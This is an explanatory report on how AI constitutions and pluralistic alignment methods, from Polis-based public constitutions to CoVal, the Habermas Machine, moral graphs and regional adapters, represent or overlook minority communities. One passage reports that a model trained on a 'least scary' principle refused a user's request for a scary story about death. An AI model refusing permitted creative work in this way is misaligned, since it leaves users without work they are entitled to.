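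With only two groups, most communities have no veto. If Polis placed all 15 or so participants from a community with 1.5% of the population in a group of 500, their united opposition could lower the group's agreement rate by only 3 percentage points. The effect would probably be even smaller in practice, because participants voted on an average of about 14% of the 275 statements, so only about two of the 15 would have voted on any one of them. Polis is also unlikely to separate a larger community that votes like its neighbors on honesty, politeness and most other subjects, even if it disagrees strongly with them about family or religion.

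Blair and colleagues tested how much the choice of groups matters, using ballots from the 2007 French presidential election on which voters could approve several of the 12 candidates. They calculated the results with a close copy of the Polis method. François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, came first on both of the researchers' own measures but 11th on group-aware consensus, because of how voters were clustered. The researchers then removed votes to imitate platforms where people see only some of the statements. With few votes left, the Polis ranking became unreliable. When the researchers also imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, the Polis ranking sometimes ran opposite to the one from the complete ballots.

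The experiment's 14% is in the range where the rankings became unreliable. However, the simulation had only 12 candidates, so 14% would be fewer than two votes per person, compared with 38 in the experiment. The experiment's groups were therefore probably steadier than the simulated ones.

Blair and colleagues propose dividing the participants in many ways instead of one. To score a statement, their method takes each of the other statements in turn, splits the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and checks how well the scored statement does on both sides. It then averages the results. A minority that the clusters miss would have at least some influence through the statements on which its views differ from other participants' views. But this method also rewards broad approval, so it wouldn't give region C a principle that most other people reject.

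### What eleven people could claim

Justified representation gives a large enough group a place on a list instead of a veto over it. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) applies it to platforms such as Polis. With 1,002 participants and room for 95 ideas, a group needs at least 11 people (1,002/95, rounded up). Eleven like-minded participants could therefore get an idea onto the list even if everyone else disliked it, whereas under group-aware consensus they would need most of the other 991 to agree.

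However, they lose this claim if even one of them approves anything else on the list. People who want the model to support family decisions probably also want it to be honest, and honesty is on the list. The public constitution therefore very likely satisfies justified representation already, even though it contains no ideas specific to a small group.

A developer could avoid this by reserving places. Suppose 20 of the 95 places went to statements below the cut-off, and only people's approval of those statements counted. About 51 like-minded people could then claim a place. They might use it for a rule that restricts everybody else, so the developer would still need some kind of veto over the reserved places.

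Finding such groups would also take more votes, because only one or two of 11 like-minded participants would have voted on any given statement. Halpern and colleagues prove that a platform deciding in advance which statements to show would need an impractical number of participants to guarantee justified representation. They propose using earlier participants' votes to choose which statements later participants see.

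### Which statements failed

Huang and colleagues list some statements that were left out of the constitution. Several had little support overall, including "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister." Two others divided the opinion groups. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare.

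The same disagreement underlies the question about the job abroad, which the constitution addresses only indirectly. Principles about presenting all sides and acknowledging more than one correct answer favor z, and a principle about respecting human autonomy favors x (decide for yourself). No principle clearly favors y (seek your parents' agreement first), although one about helping communities flourish might support it if read loosely.

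One of the researchers' own seed statements was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities." The constitution contains nothing like it, so it evidently fell below the cut-off, though it isn't among the listed examples of failed statements. Participants may have rejected it on principle. They approved a statement about treating everyone equally well, and some people think equal treatment rules out giving any group priority.

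The researchers had tagged eight of the 21 seeds as potentially controversial. Seven of those have no counterpart in the constitution, including statements on free speech, historical injustice, democracy and respect for non-Western perspectives. The exception is a statement about conspiracy theories. Of the other 13 seeds, ten have a clear counterpart.

Anthropic's own constitution included four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures, while the public version has none. On paper, a few employees gave foreigners more protection than a sample of Americans did, as might be expected when no foreigners could vote. But the public did add a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which has no close match in Anthropic's text. A minority can therefore get its own principle under group-aware consensus if nearly everyone else agrees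 to it.

Huang and colleagues concluded that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. Their evidence includes a polarization index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share of people who agree with a statement and the share who disagree. The index is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity, and the median statement scored 0.25. But suppose 12% of participants belong to a community that unanimously rejects a statement, and everyone else supports it. The index is then 0.24, the same as if the 12% were unconnected individuals. The index could therefore be low on every statement even if the same community were in the minority each time.

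Broad agreement is also easier to reach on broad statements. The constitution tells the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable." People can agree to a vague statement while meaning different things, but ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main reason statements win support. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) examined four sets of Polis data and found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its support in whichever of two groups favored it less, though a weak link could still exist.

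Even a short, clear principle can have effects that its supporters didn't expect. Participants approved a rule that became "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked the trained model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Participants were probably thinking of threatening chatbots when they voted, and may well have been happy for others to read ghost stories. Giving opinion groups a veto doesn't prevent impositions that they fail to recognize.

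### How the trained model behaved

The researchers trained two models with the same data and settings, one on the public constitution and the other, the standard model, on Anthropic's. The public model was about as capable as the standard one. It scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 85.2%. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They judged the standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

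The clearest difference was in social bias, which the researchers measured with the BBQ benchmark. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. A model shows bias if it tends to pick the stereotyped answer instead of saying that it can't tell. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status.

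Anthropic called this difference "clear but small." The reduction was relatively large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility. But some of the improvement may come from general caution, because the public constitution also discourages the model from giving information it isn't confident about, and a model that more often answers that it can't tell will do better on this kind of question. The researchers also compared only one final model per constitution, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

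Lower bias is good for minorities, but it doesn't mean the model follows their judgments. A model could avoid every stereotype about Muslims and still give Muslim users only secular advice about marriage.

Another test, OpinionQA, measures how closely a model's answers to American opinion survey questions match those of different groups of people. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and the public constitution didn't noticeably change that balance. But the public model's answers matched those of every political group less closely, with scores 2 to 3 percentage points lower for each group from very conservative to very liberal.

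Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. A model that declines to answer is unlike nearly every group of people, whatever their views. The lower scores don't show that training failed, since participants had asked for impartiality and people can reasonably want a chatbot not to share political opinions. The scores also don't show how small communities fared, because the researchers reported them only by political ideology.

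The experiment may have understated the effect a public constitution can have. Both models learned from the same prompts, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. If few prompts involved disability, for example, the principle about accessibility would seldom have affected which response the model learned to prefer.

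The study could have tested the effect on minorities more directly by asking members of each opinion group, and of smaller communities, which model better handled questions on which they disagree with most people. Instead, the human raters judged general helpfulness and harmlessness. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. Their analysis therefore can't show whether, for example, older or poorer participants were outvoted more often than others.

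## How have later constitutions and panels handled disagreement?

The 2023 American experiment left out statements that split the opinion groups, and the finished constitution doesn't record the disagreement. Later projects have asked people in more countries, collected their reasons and sometimes let them respond to each other. These projects differ most in how they handle judgments that most participants don't share.

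### OpenAI acts on shared views

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people to see whether they agreed with the rules it had already written. About a third lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. Participants could explain their rankings in their native language, but all had to read English, which in many countries probably favored people with more schooling.

The participants saw only prompts and responses, not the Model Spec, so OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

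The 80% depends partly on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves a lot open, and that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from human preference data. The model may have read ambiguous rules the way most people would like. The 80% is also an average, so it can hide a small group that mostly disagreed.

A reasoning model drafted some of the proposed changes. It searched for patterns in the disagreements and kept wording that brought the rankings closer to the crowd's, which favors popular changes by design. The researcher wrote other proposals, and a model checked those drafts against people's written reasons. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether they wanted the resulting rules.

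LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted a change on political persuasion. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or subject, as long as it doesn't manipulate a particular group. Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political messages to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale. Many wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had better safeguards. The October 2025 Model Spec still rules out both, except for sexual content in contexts such as art or science, and OpenAI's current rules for political campaigns still prohibit users from producing "individualized or segmented campaign messages."

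The refusals show that OpenAI made the final decision, which can help minorities as well as hurt them. People who judge one prompt at a time have little reason to think about a campaign of frightening messages to every member of a small ethnic community, and a developer can take that risk into account. But a developer that can overrule a large majority can overrule a small community even more easily. OpenAI also acknowledged that the survey revealed cultural divides on which "no single default will satisfy everyone." It left those divides to future research, which might include several defaults for people with different values.

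### What a short list leaves out

The first follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026. The participants had also rated criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. *CoVal* published these criteria in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, about 15 per prompt, even where they contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four per prompt that have high average ratings and are compatible.

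One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion requires the model to include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice, and another requires it to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version drops both of these conflicting criteria. It requires a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, and a mention of gender equality, and it keeps the preference for simple analogies.

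Averaging ratings tends to favor criteria with mild, broad support over those that divide participants. If half the participants rate a criterion 8 and the other half rate it −8, its average is 0, the same as if everyone were indifferent. A criterion that everyone rates 3 would rank higher.

Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay." Under the core version, the model should use a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The researchers' process treated these criteria as compatible, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would hardly find the second one neutral. Under a third criterion, the model should encourage the parent to express unconditional love. If the child is gay, the crowd's dominant view protects a minority within the family's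 community while overriding that community's moral judgment.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives. They tested both versions on 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, who ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Each version matched an individual's preferred response a little over 60% of the time and about three quarters of the crowd's combined ordering. The researchers concluded that the shorter core version preserves most of the signal in the longer one. That is true of the combined ranking, but all the responses in the test were versions of the crowd's earlier favorite, so nobody had the chance to prefer a response written for a minority.

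The full version is more useful for protecting minorities because a developer can see which criteria divide people and recalculate the scores for a subgroup. It also gives individuals considerable weight, because each criterion's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 scores 10, the same as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

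In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

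### Principles built from people's reasons

A developer can also collect reasons first and derive the constitution from them. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Preferences* with a method they call Grounded Constitutional AI. It extends an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles that would explain annotators' choices.

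Guessing why someone chose a response is unreliable because the same choice can have several explanations. In one of their examples, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English, and a longer one asks what the two words mean. The annotator chose the longer response. A model might infer that people like detail, but the annotator had written that the first response sounded snarky and dismissive. Reasons can also reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in rankings. In the job-abroad example, regions A and C both put z (both views) second. A may have done so because z leaves the decision to the user, while C may have done so because z at least brings in the parents.

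The method draws on a dataset of comparisons for which annotators wrote down their reasons, and on PRISM, whose participants described how AI should behave before they talked to any of the models. Bell and colleagues used both because annotators rarely mention problems that current models already avoid. Fairness came up in 0.7% of the annotators' reasons and 11.5% of the PRISM statements.

A language model first rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles. Software then groups similar principles, and for most groups the language model summarizes the few most typical principles. For the PRISM statements, the researchers use a clustering method designed to represent groups in proportion to their size, set so that roughly three similar statements can form their own group.

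The final selection weakens this protection. The researchers kept ten principles, five from each source. They ranked the principles drawn from reasons by how well they predicted annotators' picks, and those drawn from PRISM by how similar the statements in each group were, as a rough measure of consensus. But similarity doesn't show how many people share a view, so a minority's principle might be kept or dropped because of how its members worded their statements. Three people who wrote nearly the same sentence could outrank 300 who expressed a shared idea in different ways.

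Under the resulting constitution, the model should be friendly, accurate and impartial, and should give clear instructions. People in all three regions could accept it, but none of them could use it to predict how the model would answer the question about the job.

Fifty-one people compared this constitution with one made with the older method. Forty-one preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI used by the US population. But the older method's ten principles were almost entirely about style, such as using paragraphs and giving detailed answers, so anyone who cared about safety or fairness had only one real choice. When asked whether a pluralistic community could reasonably accept each constitution, 25 rated the new one higher, 10 rated the old one higher, and 16 rated them equally.

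Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no clear preference. The style rules scored slightly higher on fairness, possibly because a rule about paragraphs is unlikely to seem unfair to anyone. Bell and colleagues take the difference between the two surveys as a sign that people judge a constitution as a whole. This matters for minorities because a list can leave out their concerns even if they approve of every item on it.

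The people who supplied the reasons and statements didn't discuss them with each other or see the resulting constitution, so nobody pressed them to agree, but they also never approved it. Bell and colleagues say the constitution is only a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify, and that their method doesn't include this step.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine lets participants object to a draft before it becomes the group's position (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion.

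Each member of a small group, usually about five people, privately writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings. The members then write critiques of the winning statement, and the system produces revised versions for them to choose from.

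The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If three of the five members came from region A and the only drafts were x, y and z, x would win. The election therefore gives a minority no special protection. A minority can benefit only if the language model writes a compromise that the majority prefers to its first position, or if the revised statement takes account of the minority's criticisms.

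The study's analysis of the texts found some evidence that successful statements drew on dissenters' opinions while respecting the majority's position, and that revised statements gave minority critics more influence than their numbers alone would suggest. The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms a trained professional.

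It's harder to tell why members came to agree. They wrote separately, so nobody could interrupt or intimidate them, and people who only read each other's opinions didn't converge in the same way, which suggests that the drafting and criticism helped. But the procedure always ends with one statement for the group. A dissenter who reads a polished summary of what "the group" thinks may be persuaded by its arguments, or may just not want to be the odd one out. Either could raise the rate of agreement. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could converge on a well-written but false statement.

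Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, objected that some minorities may be too small to influence the statements, even though the outcome may affect them most. Small groups make this a serious problem, since about 93% of randomly chosen groups of five will include no one from a community that makes up 1.5% of the population. Garson also pointed out that participants don't get to explain their feelings to each other, which can help people understand those they disagree with.

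### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) looked for underlying agreement among people whose stated positions differed. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they report a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

A chatbot interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to when making a given choice, and turns the answers into a short description of a value. Participants then read about someone who moved from one value to another in a particular situation, and say whether the person became wiser. Each "yes" adds an arrow from the first value to the second in a network called a moral graph. For each kind of situation, the developer can train the model on the values best supported by the arrows.

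This could help with the job abroad. A person in region A who says "decide for yourself" and one in region C who says "ask your parents" might both value helping the user notice what they would regret later. If so, part of their disagreement is about advice rather than values. The graph can also rank values differently by situation. It might rank independence above loyalty in general, but below it when the parents depend on their child's income.

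About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't rank first. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated them as experts. A small group's values can therefore rank highly if others recognize that the group understands something they don't.

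However, the question participants are asked assumes that one value is wiser than the other. Value pluralists would say that duty to one's parents and independence can conflict without either being the more mature value. If most participants come from region A, they may see region C's value as a stage people grow out of, and the graph will record this as moral progress. The interviewer can also influence people through the choice of wording, so someone who begins with a religious rule may end up approving a description of their values that sounds more like therapy. Since the trial covered only Americans, it couldn't show how often people from very different cultures agree on which changes are wise.

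The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the 2023 American experiment, now runs Global Dialogues. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's written answers. The organization publishes the results by group, so people can see where they disagree. A round with 60 countries would average only about 17 people per country, so the project is better suited to finding questions that divide people than to establishing what a particular country thinks. Developers are free to ignore the results.

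### Writing the disagreement into the constitution

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a constitution that records disagreement as part of its text. They have national models in mind, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and model developers would decide. It would give each provision one of three statuses:

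- **Settled:** deliberation has produced a text without serious objections. Basic rights and hard safety limits belong here from the start.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after deliberation. The constitution contains a primary wording and one or more minority wordings.
- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the model will operate under conflicting national laws.

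A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed deliberation, comes from a constituency and not just scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. Whoever asks for contested status must show that the disagreement meets all three criteria.

Region C's answer to the job question would probably qualify. The provision's primary wording might favor x, with y recorded beside it. The two would have equal standing, and the document would note who supported each and why. The same committee would write both, because a separate group might draft the minority wording badly, and the minority would then lose the argument even though the constitution officially preserved its view.

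The record would also help identify persistent minorities. If the same community's position appeared as the minority wording in version after version, anyone could see the pattern and ask whether the process was fair. Readers couldn't see this in a constitution that kept only the winning text. Courts publish dissenting opinions for similar reasons, and later majorities sometimes adopt them.

Of all these processes, this one puts the least pressure on people to agree, because deliberation can end in an acknowledged disagreement. But the criteria may exclude some of the people who most need protection. Gay residents of a conservative region may be too scattered or too frightened to present themselves as a constituency. A small community may struggle to prove that its members disagree as a group, since 15 survey respondents aren't enough to establish what it thinks. A majority convinced of its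 own view can also easily mistake a minority's values for a lack of information.

Giving positions equal standing in the text also doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them equally. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to training and deployment. A model might present all the recorded positions, refer the matter to a human, or use the primary wording by default and offer minority wordings where they apply. With the last option, a user in region C who doesn't know about the other wording would still get x.

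### What the simulation assumes

Beltoft and colleagues tested their process with simulated participants. In each run, 1,000 citizens propose and challenge provisions over 100 rounds, and a committee of 50 votes on them. Half the committee members are developers, and the other half are citizens chosen by lottery. Some citizens are bad actors who try to get harmful provisions adopted or flood the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless.

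At least 95% of runs succeeded as long as bad actors pushing harmful provisions made up no more than 55% of citizens. The limit was 80% when bad actors only made false claims of disagreement. The researchers conclude that the process can work even if half of its citizens are bad actors.

That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that every developer on the committee is honest. If half the citizens are bad actors, they hold about a quarter of the 50 seats. In the simulation, a bad actor votes for a harmful proposal 95% of the time, and an honest member does so by mistake 15% of the time. A harmful proposal therefore gets about 17 or 18 votes on average, well short of the 25 it needs. If citizens held all 50 seats, it would get 27 or 28 and usually pass. The researchers also varied the share of developers. When at least three quarters of citizens were bad actors, a committee with 75% developers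 kept out nearly all harmful provisions, but one with 25% developers let nearly all of them in. They acknowledge that giving developers so many seats reduces the citizens' power.

The simulation also treats harm as a fact. Each provision has a hidden label, harmful or not, and honest members usually recognize it. In real disputes over values, people disagree about which provisions are harmful. Many people in region A might consider y harmful because it discourages independence, and people in region C might say the same of x. If a committee rejected y, it would have kept out a harmful provision by region A's standards but silenced a minority by region C's.

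The bad actors also don't coordinate the way a government or religious organization might, and the simulated citizens don't belong to any communities. The program randomly marks 15% of provisions as the subject of genuine disagreement, and each honest committee member recognizes such disagreement 90% of the time, whoever is dissenting. If members vote independently at that rate, an honest committee almost never misses genuine disagreement. But if an unfamiliar community's dissent looked genuine to each member only 40% of the time, the committee would recognize it in only about one case in ten. The simulation doesn't show which figure is closer to reality.

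Even with no bad actors, the committee granted only 82% of genuine claims of disagreement, mainly because it could handle just 20 items per round and hundreds were still waiting at the end. False claims made the queue much longer. A small community is especially vulnerable to such delays because it has few people to press its case. It will also seldom hold a seat on the committee, so people who don't share its view will usually decide whether its wording enters the constitution.

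## Can one model behave differently for different communities?

A constitution can include region C's wording beside region A's, but users in region C benefit only if the model applies their region's wording when talking to them. This requires a conditional policy, which varies with the user. The developer then no longer needs one answer to the job question for everybody, but has to decide what should vary and how the system will find out what different users want.

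### Three forms of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define three ways for a model to reflect disagreement.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. For the job abroad, the model's answer would look much like z, which sets out both views. All users would see region C's view described, but users in region C wouldn't get the advice they prefer. Whoever sets the threshold for "significant" also decides whether that view appears at all. A threshold of 15% of annotators would include region C's favorite, and 25% would leave it out. If the threshold is too low, the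 model gives weak claims the same standing as strong ones.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring coverage, the share of people's views that appear in the model's answer, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people hold. If people hold three views and the model lists four, two of which match, coverage is 67% and validity is 50%. In the studies they mapped, researchers had tested this form of pluralism only against whole populations, never against the views of a particular country or subgroup.

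Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully follows a view once somebody specifies it. If a user writes "we decide these things as a family," or a deployer in region C puts something similar in the model's instructions, the model gives y. This helps region C most, because people there get the advice itself. A dissenter in region C can steer the model toward x in the same way, unless the deployer's instructions prevent it. Somebody still has to decide which views the model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce the people they describe to stereotypes.

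A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If that population is all 100 annotators, the model follows the random-annotator rule and gives y 19% of the time. Matching region C alone would raise that figure but keep the rule's main drawback, which is that people often get an answer they didn't want. If 80% of people there wanted y and 20% wanted x, 68% of users would get the answer they wanted, compared with 80% if the model always gave y. Matching a distribution therefore suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a person seeking advice.

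A model can also match a group's answers closely overall while leaving out a minority. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the minority's answer.

### Ways to make behavior conditional

The easiest way for a deployer to adapt a model to a community is to add an instruction, such as "the user lives in region C" or "give weight to family obligations", to the text that the model receives before the conversation. The deployer can change the instruction at any time, but its effect depends on what the model has already learned about the community.

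A developer can also make the reward model conditional, most simply by training one for each region. Individual users supply too little data for this, so some methods in the review by Halpern and colleagues learn a few reward components that everyone shares, then estimate from a handful of choices how heavily each person weighs them. The score that user $u$ would give answer $a$ is

$$r_u(a) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(a)$$

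where $r_k(a)$ is the answer's score on component $k$ and $w_{u,k}$ is the user's weight for that component. Suppose one component rewards independence and another rewards family agreement. If x scores 1 and 0 on them, and y scores 0 and 1, a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives x a score of 0.2 and y a score of 0.8. A judgment that none of the components captures is still lost, and a small community contributes little data to learning them. Separate reward models for groups have a different weakness, which Halpern and colleagues note in their work on calibrated rewards. They usually assume stable, coherent groups, while real preferences shift and the developer may not know who belongs to which group.

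Regional adapters store a region's adjustments in a small add-on to the shared model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the developer freezes each large matrix $W$ of the model's parameters and trains two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, to modify it:

$$W' = W + sBA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A developer can therefore store dozens of regional adapters in little space and load whichever one fits the conversation.

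Another approach is to keep several specialized models and let a general model consult them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, Modular Pluralism. For the job abroad, models specialized for regions A, B and C would each write a comment, and the general model would combine the comments into one reply. The developer can inspect each comment separately. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, no weighting of the comments can represent a community for which nobody built a model. The combined reply can also leave out a comment, most likely an unusual one.

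### Merging can remove the minority again

Running several models costs more than running one, so a developer may want to merge the regional models by averaging their parameters. Merging them brings back the problem that the separate models were meant to solve.

Some merging methods do more than average the models. *SeMe* (2025) describes a step that discards a model's changes where they differ in direction from those of most other models. Suppose fine-tuning raised one parameter by 1 in four regional models and lowered it by 3 in the fifth. A plain average raises the parameter by 0.2, so the fifth model still weakens the change. If the developer first discards the fifth model's change, the average is 1, the same as if the fifth region had not taken part. This arithmetic doesn't prove that a merged model would lose region C's view, because a single parameter doesn't contain a value judgment,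 but the procedure does nothing to protect that view.

Two experiments tested how merging models affects language skills, not values. In *Merge and Conquer* (2026), simple interpolation between models seemed to work best for most combinations of language and task, but it did worst for Basque, the language with the fewest resources. *BYOL* (2026) merged a general model with a specialist in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. Putting more weight on the specialist improved Chichewa and worsened English, and the average was best with 60% of the weight on the specialist. On tests of bias and toxicity, the merged model was about as safe as the general one, while the unmerged specialist did worse. The weight on the general model that preserves safety could also weaken local value judgments.

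### What happens when a prompt names a country

Cultural prompting means telling a model which country or culture to take into account. Researchers often test it with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an Anthropic model GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from this survey and from Pew Research Center surveys. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers moved toward that country's. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect.

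However, the model could exaggerate a group's views. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. The model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would answer. It gave "acceptable," the most common Russian answer, a probability of only 0.5%.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used ten survey questions to place five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories on a two-dimensional map of values. The models included GPT-4o, which was added in the 2024 version. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's mean distance from the countries and territories was 2.42. Telling it to answer as an average person from each place reduced the mean to 1.57 and brought its answers closer to the values of 71% of the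 places. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on 101 questions, using 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt only translated the question. The others also said the user was from the country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table uses their averages to show how much of the original gap between the model and the survey each prompt closed. A negative number means the gap widened.

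| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Telling a model only where a user is from made its answers slightly more representative of that country. With that prompt, GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ended up only 0.007 closer to the country's answers. A chatbot that knows a user's country and gives ordinary advice is in much the same position.

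GPT-5.4 did far better at predicting what people in a country would say, so it evidently had knowledge that it didn't apply when told where the user lived. That may be the right behavior, since a user who mentions living in Egypt hasn't asked for the typical Egyptian opinion. A deployer that wants local advice should say so explicitly. Even then, success will probably vary by subject, since the prompts worked best on religion, gender roles and work, and worse on democracy and trust in institutions.

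### Training toward one group can hurt another

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could help the groups that a model represented worst. They defined 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education, and compared each group's survey answers about religion with a model's imitation of them. Bielik, a Polish model, did worst on five American groups. In less than 15 minutes, the researchers trained an adapter on 1,180 examples of those groups' answers to questions on other subjects.

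The error on the religion question fell by an average of 16.8% for the five American groups and by 10.4% for Slovaks, whose answers on religion resemble those of Americans. But it rose by 50.2% for the Chinese groups, which are much less religious. Across the 58 groups that the researchers hadn't targeted, the average change was small and not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the larger error for the Chinese groups.

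The method failed on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model. Training it on five Chinese groups increased the error for those groups by an average of 13.9%. Both models are small and the evaluation used one survey question, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

The researchers applied the American adapter to everybody, so the harm to Chinese groups isn't a decisive argument against regional adapters. A developer who loaded it only for Americans would avoid harming Chinese users, as long as the system could tell the two groups apart. Merging the adapter into the shared model would remove that protection. The training data contained only each group's most common answer to each question, so the adapter learned nothing from dissenters within the five groups.

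### Location, language and community

A user's location, language and community are different things. Arabic speakers live in many countries, and a Muslim in Berlin may write to a chatbot in German. A model that is fluent in a language also may not reflect the values of the people who speak it. In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), Google's Gemma models became more culturally aligned as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models showed no such benefit outside English.

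*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all in Europe. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how closely individuals agreed with it. Adding 15 personal characteristics, such as religion, education and income, raised the range to between 27.8% and 42.8%, which still left more than half of the variation unexplained. Muslims agreed with the models less than any other social group in the study, and people who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority also agreed less than average.

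Location is still useful. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to have similar social profiles, so country carries information that the personal characteristics miss. A developer can reasonably use location to choose which currency or emergency number to mention. For the question about the job abroad, though, location is only weak evidence of what a particular user wants.

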